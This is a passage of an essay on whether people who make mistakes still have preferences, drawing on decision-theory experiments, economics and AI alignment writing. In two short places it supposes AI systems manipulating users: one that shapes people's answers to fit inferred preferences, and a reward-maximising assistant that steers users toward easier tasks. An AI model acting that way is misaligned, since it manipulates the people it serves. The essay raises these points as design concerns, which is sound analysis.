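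Dina picked C over A every time. The count is only 10 because that pair came up less often than the others, so it does not show that she was less sure about it. If the estate agent had shown her C and A a hundred times instead of ten, the best ranking would have been C, A, B. So the method may attribute a different preference to her merely because the agent arranged different viewings.

Apesteguia and Ballester's method has a stronger justification for some agents. Lu and Netzer discuss Apesteguia and Ballester's proof that the method recovers the true preference for a large class of models of imperfect choice. Roughly, these are models in which the agent is always more likely to pick a better option than a worse one. Dina does not fit any of them, because whatever her true ranking is, she always picks the worse flat from at least one pair. Lu and Netzer also examine whether the result extends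 to consumers who can buy any quantity of each good, and find that it does for some models of interest but not for others.

If Dina is not just making occasional slips, we might explain her choices by a procedure. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, analyse a set of four choices with exactly the pattern of hers, including the choice of A from all three. Three models explain them without any mistakes in carrying out the procedure:

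- In the shortlisting model, she rejects C whenever B is available, and then chooses by the ranking C, A, B.
- In one model of limited attention, her ranking is A, B, C, but she overlooks A when C is the only alternative.
- In another, her ranking is B, C, A, but she overlooks B whenever A is available, and overlooks C as well when all three are.

Each explanation uses a ranking with a different flat at the top. Akgün and Gerasimou find 12 ways to fit the first model to these choices, 11 ways to fit the second and 6 ways to fit the third. If we instead assume that Dina maximises a single ranking but allow her one mistake, only the ranking A, B, C fits.

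Akgün and Gerasimou find a similar contrast in two experiments that Paola Manzini ran with members of an online network for knitters, who chose among four dresses or five ponchos. Of the 613 participants, 364 chose consistently with a single ranking. The first limited-attention model explained the choices of 75 of the 82 inconsistent participants who chose dresses, and of all 167 who chose ponchos. But it also explained all 10,000 sets of random poncho choices. After they discarded explanations that were needlessly far from rational choice, an average of 8 remained for each dress chooser whose choices the model explained, and 79 for each poncho chooser. When they assumed that each participant had a single ranking and made as few mistakes as possible, an average of about 1.5 rankings remained possible per participant, and usually just one.

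A single ranking also fit the choices of most of the inconsistent participants more closely than would be plausible if they had chosen at random. This is some evidence that they had a ranking and occasionally departed from it. But the method can single out one ranking only because it assumes that people usually choose what they rank highest. If Dina overlooks B whenever she sees A, the ranking that implies the fewest mistakes is the wrong one.

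### Three tests of risky choices

One way to learn what people prefer is to ask them. Armstrong (2016), in *What does an imperfect agent want?*, calls their answers a proxy measure. The answers are real data, and using them this way doesn't assume that anyone has perfect access to her own preferences. But a machine that defined someone's preference by her answers would have an incentive to manipulate those answers. Armstrong favours what he calls modelled irrationality, in which researchers find out which errors people are prone to, correct for them and infer preferences from what remains.

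To attribute preferences to people who make mistakes, researchers need to recognise those mistakes. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of doing so in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*. They call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's objectives and unlimited ability to calculate would have chosen differently. Not every improvable choice is a mistake, since a shortcut may be worth taking when thinking takes a lot of effort.

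This definition takes the person's objectives as given, and Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could show them to be wrong. If someone knows exactly what sugary drinks do to her health and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, we can't refute her by citing consequences she has already considered.

In the main experiment, 999 people each made 20 choices. Some were between a certain payment and a gamble, such as $16 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $30. The certain payment was always a dollar more or a dollar less than the gamble's average payoff. Since the two cases were equally common, someone who cared only about average payoffs would take the certain payment half the time. Other choices offered the same prizes with both chances divided by five, such as a 20 per cent chance of $16 or a 10 per cent chance of $30. Independence implies that this change should not affect anyone's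 choice.

Participants took the certain payment about three-quarters of the time. They chose the safer option around 15 percentage points less often when the chances were smaller, a pattern that economists call the common ratio effect. The researchers wanted to know whether the caution and the common ratio effect express preferences or errors. For comparison, they included tasks that looked similar but involved no risk, such as a choice between $16 and 0.5 × $30. There one answer is objectively right. The three methods gave these results:

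| Method | Assumption | How often people took the safe option | What it implies about caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking understanding | People who misdescribe their options may choose badly | 75% if they described the options correctly, 67% if not | No sign that it is an error |
| Asking about confidence | People doubt the choices they make badly | 78% if their confidence was 50 or more out of 100, 43% if lower | Lack of caution is the error |
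| Matching patterns | The same pattern has the same cause | 76% with risk, 64% for the corresponding option without risk | Caution is the error |

The methods' results conflicted in the same way for the common ratio effect. An analyst who excluded low-confidence choices would attribute even more caution to the participants, while one who relied on matching patterns might conclude that they really wanted the highest average payoff.

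Bernheim and colleagues then found that checking people's understanding missed about a quarter of the errors in the tasks without risk, where they could count them. To study confidence, they asked 600 new participants why they had felt less than fully confident about risky choices. For half of these choices, the main reason was that the chosen option was risky. Someone can be sure that she was right to gamble and still be unsure whether she will win, so this reason does not imply doubt about the decision. The main reason implied that the choice could be improved in only 22 per cent of cases.

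Matching patterns failed for a different reason. Many participants mistook the tasks without risk for gambles. They took the apparently safe option 71 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for those who recognised that there was no risk. So the pattern appeared mainly because people applied their usual attitude to risk where there was none, which doesn't show that the attitude itself is an error.

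Bernheim and colleagues conclude that current methods based on confidence and patterns are not suited to finding the errors that checks on understanding miss. Even checks on understanding require some knowledge of what people care about. Someone who wants the highest average payoff needs to know the average, but another person may not. If researchers test everyone on the average, they may wrongly diagnose the second person with a misunderstanding, but if they test nobody, they may miss the first person's error.

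### Looking inside the agent

A natural reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that they consider only behaviour, whereas we can often find out how an agent is built. In their example of this, Alice and Bob are playing poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely. But he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has the tens.

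If Alice is a program, we can read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. We can tell these versions apart by reading the code, which we could not do from her choice alone. We can also rule out the pair with a planner that ignores preferences, since Alice's decision depends on how likely she is to win.

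But we can only read the code this way if we know that a variable named something like "chance of winning" represents that chance. The programmer's labels don't guarantee it, and a brain has no labels. We could watch what a human Alice does when she already knows Bob's cards, but then we would be assuming that she acts sensibly in that situation.

Even when we know what every part of a program represents, we may not be able to tell its preferences from its errors. Suppose a chess program counts a bishop as worth six pawns, about twice the usual value, and passes up a win to save a bishop. It may prefer to win but overestimate bishops, or it may value bishops for their own sake. Both accounts are compatible with all of the code. We could ask what the designer intended, but that assumes we should judge the program's errors by the designer's aim. We could also check whether the value it gives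 bishops falls as it learns from its games, but that assumes learning brings the program closer to what it prefers.

The anti-rational pair is less of a problem. Some programs score how bad each option is and choose the one with the lowest score, and nobody concludes that they are seeking bad results. What the score means depends on how the program uses it. If functionalists such as Beck are right that a preference is whatever plays a certain role in producing choices, then a state that always drove the agent away from what it supposedly favoured would not be a preference. This rules out a complete reversal, but not an agent that regularly acts against its preference in one area of life.

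Knowing how people are built can narrow the possibilities in a similar way. If we discovered that Ana chooses the coast because of a false memory and switches to the mountains whenever someone corrects it, we would have good reason to call her earlier bookings mistakes. We would be assuming that a choice based on a false belief expresses her preference less well than one based on a true belief, but that is much easier to accept than a general claim that her choices are nearly rational.

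### Hard to identify or absent

Armstrong and Mindermann's result is compatible with erring agents having preferences. If someone tells us that two numbers multiply to 12, we can't tell whether she is thinking of 3 and 4 or 2 and 6, but she may well have a particular pair in mind. Similarly, an agent's behaviour could result from one particular preference and planner even though many other pairs would fit it. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves refer to a true pair that we can't identify by favouring simplicity.

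Whether the inference works depends partly on what a preference is. If it is a real state of the agent that helps to cause her choices, as Dietrich and List think, it can exist even if nobody could ever identify it. On an interpretivist view such as Dennett's, having a preference consists in behaving in ways that are best interpreted by attributing that preference, so if two conflicting interpretations are equally good, there is no further fact about which is right.

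Even an interpretivist need not treat every tie between interpretations as a gap in the agent's preference. Davidson compared some differences between interpretations to the difference between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Similarly, doubling λ and halving Ana's utilities changes the numbers but leaves the mountains first in her ranking. The three explanations of Dina's choices, however, put different flats first.

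Ordinary facts may settle the matter in Dina's case. If eye tracking showed that she never looked at the details of flat B when A was available, that would support the third explanation. She would then have had a preference all along, though one that was hard to identify from her choices alone.

Some economists deny that people who make mistakes have an inner rational agent whose preferences such evidence could reveal. But Dina's conflicting choices alone don't show that she has no preference between A and C. These economists would also have to argue that nothing else about her settles the comparison, including what she noticed, what she remembered and what she would choose if someone pointed out the conflict. Even then, she might lack a preference only between that pair. She could still prefer flat A without a pointless fee to flat A with one, in which case paying the fee by accident would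 be a mistake.

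## Accounts that do without preference

The economists who deny that people have an inner rational agent think theorists rely too heavily on preference, and so do other critics, who would replace it with habits, choices, opportunities or values. Any replacement has to help people predict what someone will do, explain why she did it, tell her that she has made a mistake, and advise her about her next decision, as preferences do now.

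An experiment reported in 1990 by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler is a good test for these proposals. They gave some students a coffee mug and asked whether they would sell it back at each of a range of prices. They asked other students to choose between a mug and each of the same amounts of money. Both groups would leave with either a mug or money, so they faced the same problem apart from its wording. But the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers.

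Each student saw only one version. Suppose Finn would give the median answer to either. Offered $5, he keeps the mug if he already owns it, but takes the money if he has to choose between the two. The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that this difference seems irrational, but that we don't know whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

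### Habits, morals and biases

Nesov's opponent wanted to reserve the word "preference" for designed agents and to speak instead of people's morals, habits and biases. The opponent also compared how designed agents and people change. An agent that stores its goals in a separate component can test a change to them without simulating its whole mind, and its existing goals determine whether it makes the change. When a person changes her mind about what matters, any part of her mind may have contributed. The opponent therefore suggested saying that people modify their minds, not their preferences.

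Finn's habit of holding on to his possessions predicts his behaviour better than any fixed ranking of mugs and money could. It also partly explains his behaviour, since the same habit may account for the old coats in his wardrobe. But if Finn asks whether he should accept $5 for the mug, telling him that he usually keeps things doesn't help. We could call the habit a bias and conclude that he should sell, but only if we knew what he would do without it and why that would be better. Morality is unlikely to settle the matter, because neither keeping a mug nor selling it is wrong. Where his morals do settle a question, they give him a standard that his choices can fail to meet, which is what Nesov meant by a preference.

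The opponent ran into this problem when discussing signalling. Someone may sincerely believe she gives to charity to help others, yet give only when her friends will hear about it. To describe such people, the opponent distinguished their "signalling-preferences" from their "acting-preferences", and so applied the disputed word to humans after all.

Keeping an agent's goals in a separate component also doesn't prevent the agent from making mistakes. If an engineer stored the one-sentence goal of the agent that bets on programs in a separate file, the agent would still lose infinitely many bets. A separate component makes the goal easier for us to find and change, but the agent's choices can still fail to match it, so we need to distinguish the goal from the choices in designed agents as well.

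### Choices alone

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer take the stricter view that economics is about choices and has no use for evidence about what happens in people's heads. *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a set of slides for a talk with Pesendorfer, gives two arguments for this view.

Some neuroeconomists trace much risk-averse behaviour to fear responses in the amygdala, a part of the brain. A finance textbook says that someone is risk averse if and only if her utility function is concave, which means that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. According to the slides, these statements do not conflict, because "risk aversion" means different things in the two disciplines. The textbook definition describes a pattern of choices and makes no claim about the brain, so a brain scan can't refute it.

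The other argument is that economists define welfare in terms of choice. Evidence cannot disprove a definition, though economists could replace it. If an economist uses "better off" to mean only that someone has what she would choose, he cannot coherently say that she chose what was worse for her.

Finn's mug shows what this approach leaves out. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin explain cases like his with a model in which people compare outcomes with a reference point and may mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. In the version the slides discuss, the reference point is the option the person ends up choosing. The slides state that this model allows exactly the same choices as a much simpler assumption. Under that assumption, a person can compare any two options, though her rankings may run in a circle, and she chooses only options she ranks at least as high as everything else on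 the menu. An observer with only a record of choices therefore could not tell the two theories apart.

But Kőszegi and Rabin also use their model to criticise people's choices. They think giving up a mug really hurts, but the feeling passes quickly, and people behave as if they would miss the mug for much longer. If so, Finn's mistake is to ask too much when he sells. This is a claim about how long he will feel the loss, which we cannot learn from the two choices he makes when someone offers him $5.

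Defining preference as choice therefore works well for prediction, as it did for the chess program with one second on its clock. It doesn't help us advise Finn, because his choices favour the mug in one situation and the money in the other. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that advising him is not an economist's job. That is a reasonable limit on the discipline, although economists may not keep to it. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices, because no general procedure for eliciting choices could reveal everything in its theories.

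People also apply the word "mistake" to their own choices. Caltech's *Mistakes and rethinking behavioral economics* describes a study in which people chose between lotteries, such as a coin toss for either $3 or $20, and sometimes violated a principle of rational choice. When researchers asked them why, they said that they hadn't noticed the conflict, that they thought the principle was good, and that they wanted to change their choices. A record of choices would include both the old and new ones, but it wouldn't show that the new ones were corrections. We can't assume the later choice is the right one, since people also change their choices because they are tired or want to please someone.

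These participants may have wanted to please the researchers, who had drawn their attention to the principle, so their agreement is weak evidence that the principle is correct. It is better evidence that people judge their own choices by some standard, since the participants understood what it would mean to choose badly and wanted to choose again.

### Answers made when someone asks

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a conflict that does not depend on ownership. In experiments published in 1971, people compared pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet offered a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the bet they were more likely to win but put a higher price on the other. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

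Two invented bets illustrate the problem. The safe bet has a 90 per cent chance of paying $10, and the long shot has a 20 per cent chance of paying $45, so each is worth $9 on average. Suppose Gita chooses the safe bet over the long shot but, when asked for her lowest selling prices, says $8 for the safe bet and $11 for the long shot. She would then take $9.50 over the safe bet, the safe bet over the long shot, and the long shot over $9.50.

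Gita's preferences form a circle, as Dina's did, but Dina always answered the same kind of question. Gita's answers conflict because she answered two kinds. A common explanation is that people choosing between bets pay most attention to the chance of winning, whereas people naming a price in dollars start from the prize, which is also in dollars, and do not reduce it enough. On this view, Gita constructed an answer each time instead of looking up a ranking she already had, and the form of the question affected her answer.

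This theory predicts people's answers better than a fixed ranking does, because we can use it to work out which question will produce which answer. Its implications for mistakes are less clear. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, in which workers chose free snacks that would arrive a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, when they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. This was true whatever time of day the snack was due to arrive. If it was due in the late afternoon, a hungry worker may have had a better idea of what she would want than one who had just eaten lunch, so her hunger may not have led her into a mistake, though it seems natural to blame it.

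Even if people construct all their preferences, they may construct some of them badly. A translator creates a new text, but it can still be a poor translation because there is an original to compare it with. The workers also had something to base their answers on, such as how much they cared about their health and how much they enjoyed chocolate. If hunger made a worker briefly forget her health, she may have chosen badly by her own standard. Only a more radical version of the theory, on which people have nothing beyond the answers they give, would rule this out.

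Leonard Savage once had to decide whether he had found a mistake in his preferences or constructed a new one. The economist Maurice Allais had presented him with two choices, one between Gambles 1 and 2 and the other between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage preferred Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, a combination that his own axioms forbid. He then rewrote the gambles so that one draw from 100 numbered tickets settled all of them:

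| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

In each choice, the last column makes no difference, because both gambles pay the same there. Without that column, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Savage decided that he really preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, and believed that he had corrected an error.

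A psychologist who thinks preferences are constructed could say that the table led Savage to build a new preference, just as the original wording had led him to build the old one. As with Dina's circle, consistency does not determine which choice to change, so someone else could keep Gamble 4 and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Savage accepted that deduction is of little use here and that one has to decide by reflection. His reflection may have shown him what he already cared about, or settled a question that had been open. Either way, he thought some answers were better than others.

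### An agent inside the agent

Infante and colleagues object to what Hausman calls preference purification. Economists who purify preferences treat a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what she would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rely on this idea when they recommend nudges, changes in how options are presented that are meant to leave people "better off, as judged by themselves".

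In Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example, cafeteria customers tend to take whichever food is most prominent. Suppose the director wants to arrange the food to best serve the true preferences of Joe, a customer who will take either cake or fruit, whichever is at the front. Thaler and Sunstein define bad decisions as those that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has all these advantages but is otherwise like Joe, and ask whether the position of the cake would affect his choice.

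SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He recognises that the cake's position on the counter doesn't make it more valuable. But these facts may not determine which food is better for him, all things considered, and nobody has shown that there must be a way to weigh them. If they don't determine it, SuperReasoner has no preference between the cake and the fruit. He still feels Joe's inclination to take what is in front of him, and Infante and colleagues find no principle of sound reasoning that he would violate by following it. His choice would then depend on the display, so the director would learn nothing from it about where to put the cake.

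If a rational agent must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap himself, arbitrarily if necessary. But it would be very odd to say that Joe had this made-up ranking all along.

Infante and colleagues conclude that preference purification assumes an inner rational agent that always knows what it wants but is trapped in a psychological shell, which distracts it, misinforms it and prevents it from acting. *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, a later paper by Sugden, repeats the complaint that economists give this agent no psychology and do not describe how it reasons. Kahneman had argued in 1996 that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do.

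Some economists might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective kind of thinking that psychologists call System 2. Infante and colleagues think this is unlikely to work. System 2 probably evolved later than the fast, automatic processes of System 1, and seems to help when those processes run into difficulty. We have no reason to expect that it could produce a complete set of preferences on its own.

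Hausman's own account of preference is a partial reply. He thinks Joe has reasoned badly if he ranks the cake above the fruit in one display and below it in another, but he denies that sound reasoning must always produce a ranking. He also denies that well-being consists in satisfying preferences. He regards preferences as evidence of what is good for people, and as good evidence only when people are well informed, thinking of their own interests, and free of flaws such as inattention or overconfidence. An economist who follows him can correct for a flaw when the correction has a clear result, without assuming that there is a flawless agent inside Joe who has ranked everything.

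Infante and colleagues answer that Hausman wants to use purified preferences in cost-benefit analysis, which requires a complete ranking of the policies being considered. This is a fair objection to using a single figure for every benefit. But an analyst could value Finn's mug at somewhere between $3.12 and $7.12 and check whether the policy is worthwhile at both prices. If it is, she doesn't need to know which price is right.

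The critics also accept that some choices are mistakes. In some energy markets, competing suppliers sell an identical product under different tariffs, and consumers often fail to choose the cheapest. Infante and colleagues consider it reasonable to call these choices mistakes, because consumers surely prefer to pay less for the same quantity. They think this case differs from the mug case because prices give the tariffs an objective order.

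But that order matters only because of what the customer wants. Suppose two neighbours each pay £100 a year more than necessary for the same electricity. One misread the table of tariffs. The other knew about the cheaper supplier but wanted to help a local firm survive. Both faced the same prices, but only the first made a mistake. To recognise this, we need to know only why each neighbour chose as they did, and we don't have to assume that either has an inner agent with a complete ranking.

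### Opportunity in place of preference

Sugden argued in 2004 that economists should judge an economy by the opportunities it gives people rather than by how well it satisfies their preferences, so they would not need to find people's true preferences. If a new market lets Finn sell his mug for $5, he gains an option and can still choose to keep the mug. An economist can count this as an improvement without knowing whether Finn will sell, whether he should, or whether he would make the same choice tomorrow.

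This criterion is a standard for institutions. It does not aim to predict or explain what Finn will do, and if he asks whether to sell the mug, it implies only that the decision is up to him. Sugden may think that this is all an economist should tell Finn. But if Finn asked a friend, the friend would need to think about how much Finn likes the mug.

One menu offers more opportunity than another if it contains everything on the other and something more. If the cafeteria has room for only one dessert, this test can't rank a menu with cake against a menu with fruit, because neither includes the other. The director could ask which dessert the customers would value more, but the criterion was supposed to avoid that question.

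A longer menu may also be worse for someone who is easily tempted. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) model a person who would choose sweets if they were available, but who would rather have a menu with only an apple on it. They can account for her without mentioning mistakes, because she could reveal what she wants by choosing between menus. Sugden would find her harder to account for, because his criterion counts the shorter menu as giving her less opportunity.

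### Values, reasons and roles

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the common practice of designing AI systems to satisfy human preferences. It accepts that people have preferences but holds that people derive them from values and reasons. If we know only that someone prefers one film to another, we know that she ranks it higher but not why. Knowing that she finds it funnier or more beautiful explains the ranking and helps us to predict what she will think of films she has not seen.

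They suggest modelling a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. Suppose a woman can either stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country where she would be materially secure but have no political freedom.

1. She evaluates the options by each of her values separately. Staying is better for her freedom, and moving is better for her security.
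2. She commensurates the values, which means that she weighs them against each other as far as she can. If she cannot say how much security would make up for the loss of her freedom, the options remain unranked.
3. She decides what to do on the basis of the resulting ranking, which may have gaps.

This model still includes preference, as the product of its second stage, and people can still make mistakes. The woman could decide to stay and then miss the deadline for renewing her lease, or she could weigh her values badly, as Dina did with the flats. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend that AI systems infer people's goals from failed plans and mistaken reasoning as well as from successful choices. A system can do this only if it distinguishes what a person is trying to achieve from what she does.

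Their other main proposal is that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, which everyone affected by the system should negotiate and agree on. An assistant can use expected utility theory to work out how to satisfy its user's preferences, but not whether those preferences are acceptable. For example, a good assistant would refuse to help a user read his wife's private messages, and we cannot derive that norm from what the user prefers.

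Norms are also supposed to help when a person's values change. If someone learns more about her options, an assistant can try to serve her better-informed preferences. But suppose a lawyer takes up painting in order to learn to love it, and eventually cares more about painting than about the law. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences formed this way need not be better informed or more rational than the old ones. An assistant that had helped her throughout would need a principle for deciding which preferences to serve, and neither set provides one.

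These are good reasons not to treat a user's preferences as the only standard for an AI system, but role norms can't replace the user's own standard. Suppose a doctor means to sign up for the night shift and signs up for the day shift by accident. She has made a mistake, even though she may be meeting every norm of her profession. Some role norms also refer back to what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that judging whether an action is helpful requires estimating the goals of the person being helped and asking whether the action furthered them. An assistant that ignored the difference between what its user typed and what she was trying to do would not be very helpful.

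Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still use preferences when they discuss how to design an AI assistant. Suppose the assistant receives a reward for each task, the reward depends on the user's instructions, and the assistant tries to maximise the total. If it receives 0.4 on average for a hard task and 0.9 for an easy one, it can expect 4 from ten hard tasks and 9 from ten easy ones, so it has an incentive to persuade users to ask for easier things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an assistant that ranks the ways of carrying out a given series of instructions but has no preference between different series. It would try to do each task well without trying to influence which tasks it receives. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how to build this at scale.

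### Which accounts contradict the argument

Most of these critics deny that a person has a complete and fixed ranking of everything. Nesov's opponent, the psychologists of constructed preference, and Infante and colleagues do so in different ways, and the evidence from mugs, bets and snacks supports them. That evidence also counts against Nesov's view that a person's preference never changes, at least if the view is meant to cover every trivial choice. But the argument for keeping the concept of preference requires only that some of an agent's choices are worse than others by the agent's own standard. For example, Joe may have no preference between cake and fruit and still make a mistake if he picks up a plastic cake from the display.

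Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preference as the basic notion because they derive it from values and reasons. Their view is also compatible with the argument that imperfectly rational agents need a concept of preference. A choice can fail to match a preference that derives from values and reasons, just as a thermometer reading can be wrong even though a gas's temperature depends on the motion of its molecules. The values behind the preference belong to the agent as much as the preference does.

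A view contradicts the argument only if it denies that agents have any standard of their own by which their choices can be mistaken. The radical version of constructed preference denies this. Sugden's criterion does not, since an economist can decline to judge Finn's choice without denying that Finn could regret it. Gul and Pesendorfer exclude such standards from economics, but someone could accept their rule at work and still admit to having bought the wrong train ticket. Their position conflicts with the argument only if we extend their rule to everything we say about people. We would then have to say that when the neighbour who misread the table of tariffs finds out and changes supplier, she is not correcting a mistake but only making another choice.
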